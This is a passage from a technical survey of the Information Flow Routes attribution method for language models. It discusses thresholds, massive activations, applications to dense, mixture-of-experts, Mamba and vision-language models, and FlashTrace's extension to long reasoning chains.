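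An FFN's equal share is 0.5 in every model, so it can pass a threshold of 0.01 with only a fiftieth of that share. Separate thresholds for heads and FFNs would help, but they would still hold attention nodes at different positions to different standards.

An alternative would be to keep the largest terms at each node until they cover a fixed share of the total, such as 80%. This adjusts to the number of terms, but it produces very large routes where importance is spread over many terms. Under any rule, route sizes are not directly comparable between models. For example, a head that appears in 90% of routes at a threshold of 0.03 in GPT-2 small has met a different criterion from one that appears in 90% of routes at 0.01 in Llama 2-7B.

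### Very large activations

In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied residual stream coordinates that are thousands of times larger than the rest, in a range of models. They count a coordinate as a massive activation if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least around 1,000 times the median. In Llama 2-7B, where the median is 0.2, a text has at most four massive activations. They appear in layer 2, stay nearly constant until layer 30, and occur only at the start token and the first period or newline. These are the tokens that behaved alike in Ferrando and Voita's experiment.

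The values barely change from one text to another, but the model depends on them. When Sun and colleagues set the four values to zero at layer 2, Llama 2-7B's average accuracy on five question sets fell from 68.95% to 36.75%, and the model could no longer predict ordinary text. When they instead set the values to their averages over other texts, accuracy was 68.94%. They therefore describe massive activations as fixed biases. In the layers after these activations appear, heads direct most of their attention to the tokens that carry them, which makes these tokens attention sinks.

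In later work, *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined six models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and found that one early FFN produces the massive activations when a single coordinate of its input is extreme. In Llama-3.2-1B this is coordinate 894. When they fed the FFN random vectors, the output had massive activations if they moved the largest value into that coordinate, but not if they moved it into others. The residual stream then carries these activations through the middle layers. The FFN's role agrees with the explanation that Ferrando and Voita cite for their first periods, in which an early FFN writes into a particular part of the vector.

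Sun and colleagues were not measuring attribution, so we can only infer how much this affects IFR's score. The 4,096 coordinates of a Llama 2-7B vector have a median magnitude of 0.2, so their combined L1 length without the massive ones is very roughly 1,000. If the two largest values they report, 2,622 and 1,547, belong to the same token, they add about 4,170. A head that contributes 50 to the length would then have an importance of around 0.05 in the ordinary vector and just under 0.01 in the one with massive activations, where a threshold of 0.01 would drop it. This could explain why every block scored close to zero at first periods. The blocks may also really add very little there, and we can't tell from the averages which explanation is right.

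For Llama 2-7B the effect may be mostly harmless. Normalisation divides such a vector by about 48 before it enters the next block, which shrinks a typical coordinate from 0.2 to 0.004. The block therefore receives almost the same input for any text, and the route loses little by omitting the words that contributed to the period. An edge that leaves a sink is easier to misread. It carries a nearly constant vector, so a route that leads from the prediction to the first period probably shows the effect of a bias term and little about the period or the sentence before it.

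Larger models could have more trouble, depending on which tokens carry the values. Sun and colleagues found large differences:

| Model | Largest values | Tokens that carry them |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 2,622 and 1,547 | Start token, first period or newline |
| Llama 2-13B | 1,264 and 781 | Start token |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100 and 5,296 | Start token, delimiters, words such as "and" and "of" |
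| Llama 2-70B | Above 15,000 | Start token, delimiters, words such as "and", "from" and "of" |

GPT-2 also has massive activations, though only at the start token, so they are not limited to large models. They also don't grow steadily with size, since the values in Llama 2-13B are about half those in Llama 2-7B. It might matter more that in Mixtral-8x7B and Llama 2-70B they also occur at some ordinary words, including "of", the last word of a prompt such as "Canada has the capital city of". If this "of" carried a massive activation, the route would start in an affected residual stream, and heads that brought in information about Canada could score too low in the middle layers. This may be uncommon, because the affected tokens in Mixtral-8x7B were mostly near the beginning of long texts. The values also generally shrink again in the last few layers.

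Outlier features are coordinates that are moderately large at many tokens. Sun and colleagues found 10 in Llama 2-7B and 25 in Llama 2-13B, none in the coordinates with massive activations. Outlier features affect far more nodes than massive activations do, but they probably matter less. The definition requires magnitudes above 6, and ten coordinates of that size would add 60 to an L1 length of about 1,000. Unless outlier features are much larger than the minimum, they should have little effect on a score based on L1 length.

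Numerical precision is a more practical concern. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that massive activations can make Google's Gemma 3 models unstable in float16, a 16-bit number format. IFR computes proximity by subtracting two lengths, which may be almost equal. In bfloat16, another common 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers around 5,000 are 32 apart, so rounding the lengths could easily hide a head that contributes 10. The LM Transparency Tool supports both formats. Computing the lengths in 32 bits would avoid this problem, even if the model runs in 16.

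### Uses on other models

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Same But Different*, used IFR and path patching, a form of patching that follows effects along particular connections, to test whether models use the same components for the same task in English and Chinese. In BLOOM-560M, a multilingual model, they extracted routes for 50 IOI sentences in each language and compared the heads' activation frequencies. The correlation was 0.72 between English and Chinese IOI, and 0.48 between English IOI and an unrelated English task, putting verbs into the past tense.

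The second figure is high for two tasks with little in common, which suggests that many heads appear in routes whatever the task. Zhang and colleagues note that IFR tends to find more generic components and larger circuits than path patching, although they give no counts. They also kept the threshold at 0.03, even though BLOOM-560M has 16 heads per layer instead of 12. Path patching then identified nearly the same functional heads in both languages, which is stronger evidence for the shared circuit than the correlation alone.

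IFR was most useful for the past-tense task in Qwen2-0.5B. Chinese verbs have no tense endings, so there is no minimally changed Chinese prompt to patch from, but IFR can run on the Chinese sentences unchanged. It found one head in layer 19 that was frequently active in English but not in Chinese, and one in layer 21 that was active in both. Path patching on the English prompts had also pointed to the layer 19 head and a neighbouring head.

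Zhang and colleagues then disabled these heads. Without the two in layer 19, English present-tense verbs moved up the model's ranking of next tokens by 83 places on average, so the heads had been suppressing the wrong tense. In Chinese, the correct verb moved up about five places. Disabling the layer 21 head and two others in that layer moved English past-tense verbs down 142 places and Chinese verbs down 202, which fits these heads' activity in both languages. Removing the FFNs in the last layers lowered English accuracy from 97% to 47%, but the share of correct top answers in Chinese barely changed, from 25% to 24%. These tests support the roles of a few heads that IFR had flagged, but they don't test whole routes. Every model in the study has fewer than a billion parameters, so the results don't show what changes with scale.

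Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) made the most extensive use of the method on larger models in *Time Course MechInterp*. They traced how OLMo-7B, an open model with 1,024 heads, came to recall facts during training. They extracted routes for 160 facts, such as Canada's capital, at 40 points in training and from the finished model. They then sorted heads into roles according to the tokens at which the heads appeared in the routes, counting a head if it was in more than 10% of the relevant routes. This frequency cut-off is separate from the threshold τ.

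The number of active heads rose from 113 to 423, or from 11% to 41% of the total. Early on, most active heads were general ones that appeared across all kinds of tokens, and heads specific to a relation or a single fact became more common later. All 32 FFNs were active throughout, even with a cut-off of 90%. Hakimi and colleagues caution that the high cut-off may make the FFNs look more general than they are, and that large components treated as one unit are likely to appear general anyway.

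Comparing training stages avoids part of the threshold problem because the number of heads and the prompts stay the same, but the vectors still change. If the residual stream or its massive activations change in size during training, the number of heads above a fixed threshold can change even if the heads do the same work. Hakimi and colleagues also report an overlap of only 0.2 between the set of heads specific to single facts in the finished model and the set in the last stage before it, and treat this as a sign of high turnover. But that stage was at 200,000 of about 650,000 training steps, so the heads had more than two thirds of training in which to change.

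The whole analysis took about 24 hours on eight GPU partitions. Hakimi and colleagues judged that patching would take too much compute to repeat across the 40 stages, so they didn't compare their results with it, and the roles remain descriptive.

Tufanov and colleagues tested the LM Transparency Tool on models with up to 30 billion parameters, which seem to be the largest on which anyone has reported running IFR. The tool supports GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2, and users can add other models. Three of the paper's screenshots show OPT-125m or DistilGPT2, a smaller version of GPT-2. In one of them, the FFN in layer 10 of OPT-125m promotes numbers above 32 after "1732", which illustrates how the tool combines routes with information about what each component writes. The test at 30 billion parameters shows that the software works at that size, but Tufanov and colleagues report no findings about the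 routes it produced. Nothing in the formulas prevents the use of IFR on larger models.

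## Models built differently from GPT-2

Current models differ from GPT-2 small in more than size. IFR can score a block if the model adds the block's output to the residual stream and that output can be split into vectors with known sources. Nearly all current language models meet the first condition. To meet the second, IFR may have to fix more quantities at the values they took during the run, as it already does with attention weights.

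### Dense transformers since GPT-2

Llama 2-7B differs from GPT-2 in its normalisation, its handling of word order and its FFNs. Ferrando and Voita ran IFR on it without discussing these differences and, judging by the algebra, they probably didn't need to.

Llama 2 uses RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain $\gamma$. Unlike GPT-2's normalisation, it subtracts no mean and adds no constant, so the matrix $L$ in IFR's formula becomes simpler:

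$$L = \frac{\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)}{\mathrm{RMS}(x_j)}$$

In Llama 2, IFR only has to freeze the root mean square. The model also has no biases in its attention matrices, so the terms add up exactly to the block's output.

GPT-2 represents word order by adding a position vector to each token's starting vector. Llama 2 uses rotary positions instead. Before a head compares two tokens' vectors to compute an attention weight, it rotates each vector by an angle that depends on the token's position. The head doesn't rotate the vectors it copies. Position therefore enters the sum only through the attention weights, which IFR holds fixed, so a route in Llama 2 doesn't show the rotation that makes a previous-token head attend to the previous token.

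The gated FFN multiplies two transformed copies of its input, one of which has passed through a nonlinear function $\sigma$:

$$m = \big(\sigma(xW_{\text{gate}})\odot xW_{\text{up}}\big)\,W_{\text{down}}$$

IFR treats $m$ as one term, so the gate doesn't change how it traces the route. Splitting $m$ by neuron also still works, because each neuron multiplies one row of $W_{\text{down}}$ by one number. Tracing credit through the block to its input would be harder, because that number is a product and the credit has to be divided between its two factors. IFR doesn't require a choice about how to divide it, unlike methods that propagate a target through the block.

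Many newer models also use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one value matrix to save memory. If head $h$ belongs to group $g(h)$, its term is $\alpha_{i,j}^{h}\,x_j L\,W_V^{g(h)}W_O^{h}$. Each head keeps its own attention weights and output matrix, so IFR can still score it separately. In Llama 2-70B, 64 heads share eight value matrices. Patching a value vector there would affect eight heads at once, so testing one head requires patching its output instead.

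Qwen2-0.5B has all four of these features. When Zhang and colleagues disabled some of its heads that IFR had flagged, verb tenses changed as they expected. This is the best direct evidence for IFR on a newer dense design, though it covers only a few heads in a small model.

Gemma 2 does require a change to the formula. It normalises each block's output a second time before adding it to the residual stream:

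$$x_i^{A} = x_i + \sum_{h}\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{i,j}^{h}\,x_j L\,W_V^{h}W_O^{h}\,P_i, \qquad P_i = \frac{\mathrm{diag}(\gamma')}{\mathrm{RMS}(a_i)}$$

Here $a_i$ is the attention block's raw output and $\gamma'$ is the second gain. IFR would have to freeze $\mathrm{RMS}(a_i)$ as well. Without $P_i$, every term would have the wrong length, and the terms would no longer add up to the node. In the earlier example, where the "Mary" term is $(1, 2)$ and the "store" term is $(-1, 0)$, the raw output is $(0, 2)$, with a root mean square of 1.41. The importance of "Mary" was 0.375 without a second normalisation, but becomes 0.30 if the second gain is 1 for both coordinates and 0.56 if it is 3 for both.

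The second normalisation also makes each head's contribution depend on the other heads. If an experimenter removes a head that supplied much of the output, the output's root mean square falls and the model scales up the other heads' terms. A score computed with frozen normalisation doesn't include this rescaling, so IFR may predict the effects of interventions less well in Gemma 2 than in Llama 2. Nobody seems to have published a test of this.

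### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model replaces most or all of its FFNs with sets of smaller ones, the experts. For each token, a router scores all the experts in a layer and runs only the best few. OLMoE runs 8 of 64, Mixtral-8x7B runs 2 of 8, and Qwen3-30B-A3B runs 8 of 128. The output is a weighted sum over the selected set $T_k(x)$:

$$m = \sum_{e\in T_k(x)} g_e(x)\,E_e(x)$$

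$E_e(x)$ is the output of expert $e$, and the gate weight $g_e(x)$ comes from the router's score. IFR can treat $m$ as one term, as it does with an ordinary FFN. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) checked this additive form on two Granite models and found it held to within about $10^{-7}$. Granite also multiplies each block's output by a fixed factor before adding it, so a route-tracing program would need to include that factor.

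IFR could also score each expert's vector $g_e E_e$ separately, with the gate weights frozen, so that a route shows which experts were involved. The search would hardly change. Eight experts and the old residual vector give nine terms, all from the same node below, so any threshold below 0.11 lets the search continue downwards.

It is less clear whether an expert with a large term matters to the prediction. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, tested four statistics that engineers use to decide which experts to delete from a model, such as how often the router picks an expert and the average length of its output vector. At 200 token positions per test, they removed the active expert that ranked highest on a statistic, then the one that ranked lowest, and compared how much each removal damaged the prediction. None of the statistics reliably predicted the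 damage in any of the layers tested, five in each of three models. The router's weight for the specific token did better, but only in the last layer of OLMoE.

Engmann and colleagues also measured how far removing an expert moved the residual stream. This distance is the length of $g_e E_e$, so it is close to what IFR scores. It grew 41-fold from the first layer to the last in OLMoE and comparably in Qwen1.5-MoE, but in Qwen1.5-MoE the token's gate weights did not predict the damage in late layers. They did not test IFR's importance itself, which also depends on direction and on the rest of the sum, but their results are a reason to doubt that an expert is necessary just because its term is large.

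Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts*, scored experts by their direct effect on the answer. Their score for a neuron vector $v$ in expert $e$ is the increase in the answer's log-probability when they add the gated vector to the residual stream $u$ and decode the result:

$$\mathcal{I}(v) = \log p(w \mid u + g_e v) - \log p(w \mid u)$$

One paper compared three mixture-of-experts models with three dense ones and concluded that the mixture-of-experts models process knowledge more efficiently per layer. The evidence for this is weak. The efficiency measure divides the total FFN gain by the number of layers, which favours shallow models. OLMoE, with 16 layers, has the lowest total gain of the six but the highest efficiency. Mixtral-8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model, and Mistral-7B, a dense one, have the same depth and nearly the same efficiency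 (0.212 and 0.211).

Their ablations are more informative. Qwen1.5-MoE runs a shared expert for every token, plus four that the router picks. The correct answer was among the model's top ten predictions in 85% of cases normally, in 82% with only the shared expert and the top-ranked routed one, and in 3% with the shared expert alone. In OLMoE, the figure was 15–19% with one expert per token and 81% with three. Engmann and colleagues found that removing seven of OLMoE's eight active experts from any one of the first ten layers barely changed the average loss. The results probably differ because other layers can compensate when one layer loses its experts, but not when every layer does.

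### Why the router chose an expert

A route can show that information passed through an expert, but not why the router selected that expert. IFR freezes the selection, along with the attention weights, but a small change in the router's input can swap one expert for another and so replace an entire term. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) demonstrates this problem using Integrated Gradients, a method that moves the input in small steps from a baseline to its actual value and adds up the gradients. The resulting scores should sum to the change in the output. On a mixture-of-experts model they did not, and taking more steps did not reliably help, because the router selects experts again at every step. Freezing the selection reduced the error. IFR avoids this error by working at a single point, but its routes don't account for the other experts the router could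 have selected.

The router's choice can be decomposed too. Its score for an expert is the dot product of a learned vector $r_e$ with the normalised residual stream, and the residual stream is a sum. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Layer Contributions to Mixture-of-Experts Routing in LLMs*, therefore write the score as

$$s_e = \sum_{c} r_e\cdot\frac{\gamma\odot c}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}$$

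where $c$ runs over the token's starting vector and the outputs of all earlier blocks. Those outputs can be split further into heads, source tokens and experts. As in IFR, the only thing to freeze in the normalisation is the root mean square. Unlike IFR's importance, each part keeps its sign, so a component can promote an expert or inhibit it. A component that adds 3 to every expert's score changes nothing about the ranking, so they measure its influence by the variance of its scores across experts.

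They applied this to four models with 7 to 47 billion parameters. In OLMoE, the token's own starting vector strongly influenced routing in the first two layers, but its influence then faded quickly. After the first few layers, earlier experts usually had more influence than attention. A single expert in layer 1 of OLMoE affected routing most around layer 6 and still had an effect near layer 10. On IOI sentences, the heads that path patching had identified as performing the task tended to influence routing more than other heads.

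To check the role of the layer 1 expert, they set its contribution to later routing scores to zero. This changed the ranking of the selected experts in layers 5, 10 and 15 far more than zeroing any other layer 1 expert did. The test only deletes a term from a recorded sum, so it mostly confirms the arithmetic. In a further ablation, they found that this expert controls whether an influential expert in layer 4 activates, and that both must be present to have a large effect.

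Javat and Kazakov (2026), in *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing*, gave the method a harder test. They converted two small dense models, SmolLM2-135M and Gemma-270M, into mixture-of-experts models with about 1.4 billion parameters. For 96 routing decisions in each, they removed earlier components, let the model recompute everything that followed, and measured the change in the gap between the last expert selected and the first one excluded. The attribution scores had rank correlations of 0.57 and 0.62 with these changes. A score that multiplied each component by a gradient reached 0.72 and 0.78, but it needs a backward pass for every decision.

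They also built a router with its own small state, which each layer writes to and only the routers read. The contributions of these writes to a later routing decision add up exactly, apart from what the router takes from the ordinary residual stream. But their rank correlation with interventions was only 0.37 in the SmolLM2 model, compared with 0.82 in the Gemma model. An exact decomposition can therefore still rank causes poorly, and the same caution applies to IFR.

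To get both parts of the explanation, someone could use IFR to find the expert and then decompose the router's score for it. Nobody seems to have published this combination. The two steps would probably need separate searches, because most of what IFR scores may not affect the router. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* splits the residual stream into a part that drives routing and an orthogonal part that has no effect on it. In six mixture-of-experts architectures, the orthogonal part preserved features such as language, token identity and position. So a term could be large enough to dominate an IFR node and still have no effect on which expert runs next.

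We may also learn little about what an expert did from its name. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) used sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations into many features that people can often interpret, to find the 20 features that best predicted each expert's selection, and then grouped those features by meaning. In gpt-oss-20b, each expert's features fell into 11.3 groups on average. An expert that handled one subject would have a single group, and 16.6 groups would be expected by chance. Descriptions based on these features scored 0.49 at predicting when an expert would run, compared with 0.30 for descriptions based on typical tokens.

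*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports more encouraging results. It found that experts are less likely than dense FFN neurons to respond to unrelated concepts, and it identified hundreds of experts with specific tasks. This is compatible with the earlier finding, since an expert can be more coherent than a neuron and still handle several subjects. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) found that the most active neurons inside an expert differed between subject areas by more than routing could explain. It would therefore be worthwhile to split an expert's term by neuron, which the algebra allows.

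### State-space and hybrid models

Mamba is the best-known state-space language model. It has no attention. Each block keeps a state of fixed size and updates it at every token, so the computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text. A route needs separate terms for earlier tokens, and unrolling the recurrence provides them. *Is Mamba Compatible with Trajectory Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2024) gives the unrolled sum as

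$$y_i = C_i\sum_{j=1}^{i}\Big(\prod_{k=j+1}^{i}A_k\Big)B_j\,x_j$$

$A_k$ determines how much of the old state is kept at token $k$, $B_j$ determines what token $j$ adds to the state, and $C_i$ determines what the block reads out at token $i$. Suppose the state is a single number, $A$ is always 0.5, $B$ and $C$ are always 1, and the inputs are 4, 2 and 1. The state is 4 after the first token, 4 after the second and 3 after the third. Each token contributes 1 to the final 3, because the first input has been halved twice and the second once.

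In Mamba, $A$, $B$ and $C$ depend on the tokens, so the split requires freezing all three. The factor that multiplies $x_j$ then plays the role of an attention weight. *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (2024), by Ali, Zimerman and Wolf, compared these implicit weights in a 130-million-parameter Mamba model with the attention weights of a transformer of similar size. The two sets of weights looked similar, and in both models the deeper layers captured links between distant tokens. The objections to raw attention weights also apply to these weights.

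The rest of the Mamba block makes an exact split harder. Before the recurrence, a short convolution mixes each token with a few preceding ones and passes the result through SiLU, a nonlinear function. SiLU of a sum differs from the sum of the SiLUs (SiLU(2) is 1.76, but SiLU(1) + SiLU(1) is 1.46), so credit can't simply be divided among the mixed tokens.

*LaTIM* (Pitorro and Treviso, 2025) applies SiLU to each token's part separately, which is only approximate. The error grew from 0.21 in the first third of a Mamba-2 model's layers to 0.57 in the last third. Pitorro and Treviso also trained a version without the activation, which makes the split exact. It translated about as well, but this doesn't help with a model that has already been trained. An alternative is to write SiLU(z) as z times sigmoid(z) and freeze the sigmoid at its value from the run. The parts would then add up exactly,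 but the method would ignore each token's effect on the sigmoid.

Pitorro and Treviso scored the resulting terms with several measures, including the ALTI formula that IFR uses. This seems to be the closest anyone has come to running IFR on Mamba. However, they compared the terms with the block's output alone, whereas IFR would add the old residual vector to that output, and they did not search for routes. On a copying task where they knew which token each output should come from, the ALTI score had an average precision of 0.47 in Mamba-1 and 0.71 in Mamba-2. The implicit attention weights scored 0.36 and 0.49. Plain vector length scored 0.41 and 0.86, slightly worse than ALTI in Mamba-1 but better in Mamba-2. The test assumes that the models copy in the expected way and involves no intervention.

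*MambaLRP* (2024), by Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, passes credit back from the output and changes the rules for Mamba's layers so that the total credit stays constant. Pitorro and Treviso compared it with their own method of combining layers by checking which German words each method credited for an English translation. In the two sizes of Mamba-1, MambaLRP had errors of 0.50 and 0.47, compared with 0.68 and 0.69 for their method. The ALTI score from the best single layer had errors of 0.55 and 0.54. A score that works well within a layer can therefore lose much of its accuracy when it is chained through the whole model, and route tracing depends on such a chain.

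Patching has also carried over to Mamba. In 2024 Ensign and Garriga-Alonso used it to work out part of an IOI circuit in a Mamba model, and found that layer 39 was a bottleneck. Researchers could compare information flow routes in Mamba with this circuit, as they did with Wang and colleagues' circuit in GPT-2 small, but nobody seems to have done so.

Hybrid models alternate Mamba and attention layers. Both kinds add to the same residual stream, so a search could use the unrolled sum in the Mamba layers and the ordinary formula in the attention layers. But the same threshold τ would be much stricter in the attention layers, because their nodes have more terms. At the 14th position, an attention node with 32 heads has 449 terms, while a Mamba node with one term per source token has 15. Pitorro and Treviso did not test hybrids but expect some to need an adapted decomposition.

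### Translation and vision-language models

Many translation models have an encoder that reads the source sentence and a decoder that writes the translation. Each decoder layer has a second attention block, cross-attention, which reads the encoder's finished vectors. If $u_s$ is the vector for source token $s$ and $\beta_{i,s}^{h}$ is the attention weight, the node after this block is

$$x_i^{C} = x_i^{A} + \sum_{h}\sum_{s}\beta_{i,s}^{h}\,u_s\,W_V^{h}W_O^{h}$$

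IFR would freeze $\beta$ and score these terms like any others. A route that reaches a source token would continue down through the encoder, where attention can also run from later words to earlier ones. Older translation models normalise after each addition, so for them IFR would also have to use ALTI's version of the sum.

ALTI+, an extension of ALTI to such models, already divides credit between the source sentence and the words translated so far. This helps detect hallucinations, because a translation that draws little on its source may be hallucinated. Ferrando and Voita cite ALTI's success at this as one reason for adopting its score. That success doesn't automatically carry over to IFR, because detecting a hallucination requires the source sentence's total share of the credit, which an IFR route doesn't give.

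Vision-language models often convert an image into a few hundred vectors and insert them into the prompt as if they were tokens. IFR then works on the language model without modification, and its routes can end at particular image positions. Following the routes into the image itself would require tracing the vision encoder and the network that connects it to the language model. Some other models use cross-attention instead, and the formula above applies to them.

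LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, uses 576 positions for an image. If a node drew on them equally, each position's importance would fall below a threshold of 0.01, and the entire image would be removed from the route. Summing the importances across the image, or across regions of it, before applying the threshold would avoid this.

Studies of how information moves from image to text have mostly used interventions. Researchers blocked attention between groups of positions in LLaVA models and found that general information about the image reached the question's tokens in the lower layers. Information about relevant objects reached them in the middle layers, and the combined result reached the last position in the upper layers. IFR routes ought to show the same sequence.

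*From independent patches to coordinated attention* (Murphy, 2026) restricts information flow in image classifiers during training. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and treats them much like tokens. Murphy placed a noisy bottleneck after each of the model's 36 attention heads and penalised the amount of information passing through. Without any attention, the model classified 69.2% of images correctly, compared with 78.2% for the unmodified model. Transmitting about one nat (1.4 bits) for every ten patches raised accuracy by one to two percentage points.

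This does not explain an existing model, because the restriction changes what the model learns, but it measures information directly, which IFR can't do. A head that writes the same long vector for every image transmits no information, yet IFR may give it high importance. These classifiers also average all their patches before the final layer, so a route would have to start from every patch at once.

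In the table, direct evidence means results from IFR itself, and the last column lists related methods.

| Design | Change needed | Direct evidence | Nearest other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm, rotary positions, gated FFN | Simpler $L$ | Llama 2-7B, descriptive; Qwen2-0.5B, a few heads tested | Router scores with frozen RMSNorm |
| Grouped-query attention | Use the shared value matrix | Qwen2-0.5B, a few heads tested | None needed for the algebra |
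| Gemma 2 | Freeze the second normalisation | None found | None found |
| Mixture-of-experts | Freeze selection and gate weights; decompose the router separately | None found | Javat and Kazakov: router attribution tested by intervention |
| Mamba | Unroll the recurrence; handle SiLU | None found | Pitorro and Treviso: same score within layers |
| Attention–Mamba hybrids | Both formulas, separate thresholds | None found | Results on pure Mamba models |
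| Encoder-decoder | Add cross-attention terms | None found | ALTI+ in translation |
| Vision-language | Group image positions; trace the vision encoder if needed | None found | Blocked attention in LLaVA |

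## Long contexts and chains of reasoning

Researchers have mostly run IFR on single sentences. Current models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, which creates two problems. The number of terms to score grows with the square of the text's length, and IFR tends to attribute the answer to the reasoning just before it instead of to the prompt.

### The number of terms

IFR has one vector for every head and every connected pair of positions. For one layer of Llama 2-7B, with 32 heads and vectors of 4,096 numbers, the totals are:

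| Text length | Connected pairs | Vectors | Memory at 16 bits per number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 5,050 | 161,600 | 1.3 GB |
| 5,000 tokens | 12.5 million | 400 million | 3.3 TB |

A text 50 times as long therefore has almost 2,500 times as many vectors. A program doesn't have to store them all, because a head copies the same transformed vector from a source token each time and only the attention weight changes. Before weighting, the 5,000-token text has only 160,000 distinct vectors per layer. The program also has to compute terms only for the nodes a route reaches. The last of 5,000 tokens receives 160,001 terms in each attention block, about as many as the whole layer has for a 100-token text, so tracing a single prediction in a long text is practical if the search doesn't branch much.

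The method becomes slow when it has to explain many predictions. The proximity score compares each term with the vector it helps form, so IFR has to repeat the comparison for every target position. An answer can have dozens of tokens, and tracing the reasoning behind it adds thousands more.

A fixed threshold is also far stricter in long texts than in short ones. At the 5,000th token, a threshold of 0.01 is 1,600 times the equal share. The methods in the rest of this section mostly avoid thresholds and score every earlier token.

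### Credit that stops at the reasoning

Pan and colleagues demonstrated the second problem on a task from RULER, a benchmark of mostly artificial long-text problems. The prompt contains statements such as "X1 = V" and "X2 = X1" scattered through irrelevant text, and the model has to follow the chain of assignments. Qwen-3 8B solved the task both with and without writing out its reasoning. The reasoning's share of the credit for the answer rose from about 80% to over 90% as the reasoning got longer.

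The recovery rate is the share of the true source tokens that a method ranks in the top 10% of the prompt's tokens. It fell from 26% when the model answered directly to below 10% when it reasoned first. A random ranking would recover 10% on average, so the scores no longer helped to find the source.

These figures come from AttnLRP rather than IFR. AttnLRP passes credit back from the output. The pilot used only one example, and its appendix attributes the recovery figures to a perturbation-based method, not AttnLRP. The exact numbers are therefore weak evidence of how badly IFR would do.

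Still, IFR should have a similar problem, because its graph has a gap at every generated token. After a model generates a token, the next position begins from that token's standard starting vector, and no edge connects this vector to the computation that produced the token. Suppose the reasoning contains "42" and the answer copies it. A route from the answer can lead to the position of "42" and down to its starting vector, but it won't show why the model wrote "42". Heads at that position also attend to the prompt, so a route may still reach the prompt, though not necessarily the part that led the model to write "42".

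Attributing an answer to the model's chain of reasoning can be correct, since the model may have copied the answer from there, but it doesn't show users which part of a long prompt led to the result.

### Explaining a whole span at once

Pan and colleagues presented FlashTrace at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. It keeps IFR's proximity score but applies it to a span of tokens instead of a single one. FlashTrace adds up the vectors at all positions in the span $S$ to get one target, $Y_S = \sum_{i\in S} y_i$, and does the same for what each source token contributed:

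$$Z_{j\to S}^{h}=\sum_{i\in S}\alpha_{i,j}^{h}\,v_j^{h}=v_j^{h}\sum_{i\in S}\alpha_{i,j}^{h}$$

Here $v_j^h$ is the vector that head $h$ copies from token $j$ before weighting. It doesn't depend on the target position, so it can be moved outside the sum. If three answer tokens attend to "Mary" with weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, FlashTrace multiplies Mary's vector by 0.6 and scores it once, whereas IFR would compute three scores.

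For a span of $M$ tokens, a context of $N$ tokens and vectors of $D$ numbers, this reduces the work per layer from roughly $M \cdot N \cdot D$ to $N(M + D)$. With a 5,000-token span and 4,096 numbers per vector, that is about 2,250 times less work. The measured speedup is smaller. On a 100-token prompt with a 5,000-token target, Pan and colleagues report that FlashTrace takes under 20 seconds and IFR over 38 minutes, a ratio of more than 130.

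The speed-up depends on a long target. On question answering with a 2,048-token context, FlashTrace took 3.58 seconds and IFR took 5.10. FlashTrace also needs the attention weights of every layer, and the memory needed to store them grows with the square of the text length. On the smaller Qwen-3 4B at 2,048 tokens, recomputing the weights one layer at a time cut peak memory from 35.4 to 13.4 GiB and raised the time from 2.0 to 2.8 seconds.

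Summing the vectors across positions before scoring can give a different result from scoring each position separately. Suppose the vectors at two answer positions are $(4, 3)$ and $(-4, 1)$, and a head adds $(2, 0)$ to both from the same source token. This term has a proximity of 2 at the first position and 0 at the second. The summed target is $(0, 4)$ and the summed term is $(4, 0)$, which gives a proximity of 0, so the source gets no credit. Pan and colleagues mention that such cancellation is possible and say they did not see it harm results.

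FlashTrace also doesn't recover the route that information takes through the model. In each layer it scores what the target positions received, normalises the scores, and adds them up over layers. It doesn't trace a source position's vector back through earlier layers, so it can credit that position with information that came from other tokens. Raw attention weights have the same fault, which IFR's search was meant to avoid.

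Pan and colleagues describe their IFR baseline as the same calculation applied to one answer token at a time and then averaged. Their comparisons therefore test IFR's score on long texts, but not the search or the threshold.

### Recursive hops

To trace an answer back through the reasoning, FlashTrace repeats the calculation. The first pass scores every earlier token by its contribution to the answer. The next pass does the same for the reasoning, weighting each reasoning token's vector by the score it has just received. This closes the gap in IFR's graph at generated tokens.

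If $w_I^{(k)}$ contains the prompt tokens' scores in pass $k$, and $\rho_k$ is the share of credit that went to the reasoning in that pass, the final scores are

$$w_{\text{final}} = w_I^{(0)} + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(\prod_{j=0}^{k-1}\rho_j\Big)\,w_I^{(k)}$$

Suppose the first pass gives 0.08 of the credit to sentence A of the prompt, 0.02 to sentence B and 0.90 to the reasoning. The second pass gives 0.10 to A, 0.30 to B and 0.60 to the reasoning. Sentence A then scores 0.08 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.17, and B scores 0.02 + 0.90 × 0.30 = 0.29. Sentence B, which affected the answer mainly through the reasoning, now ranks first. The two scores add up to 0.46 because the method drops the credit still on the reasoning after the second pass. Pan and colleagues use one such hop ($K = 1$) in their main experiments.

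### Results against IFR

Most of the tests use Qwen-3 8B and only questions that it answered correctly, usually 100 per task. In addition to measuring the recovery rate, Pan and colleagues masked the prompt tokens in order of their scores, 5% at a time, and recorded the probability the model still assigned to its original reasoning and answer. RISE is the average of these probabilities, so a lower value means the method found tokens the model relied on. MAS adds a penalty when the sizes of the scores don't match the drops in probability.

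| Task | Measure | IFR | FlashTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variable tracking, three chains of two links | Recovery (higher is better) | 0.136 | 0.698 |
| Variable tracking, one chain of ten links | Recovery | 0.155 | 0.514 |
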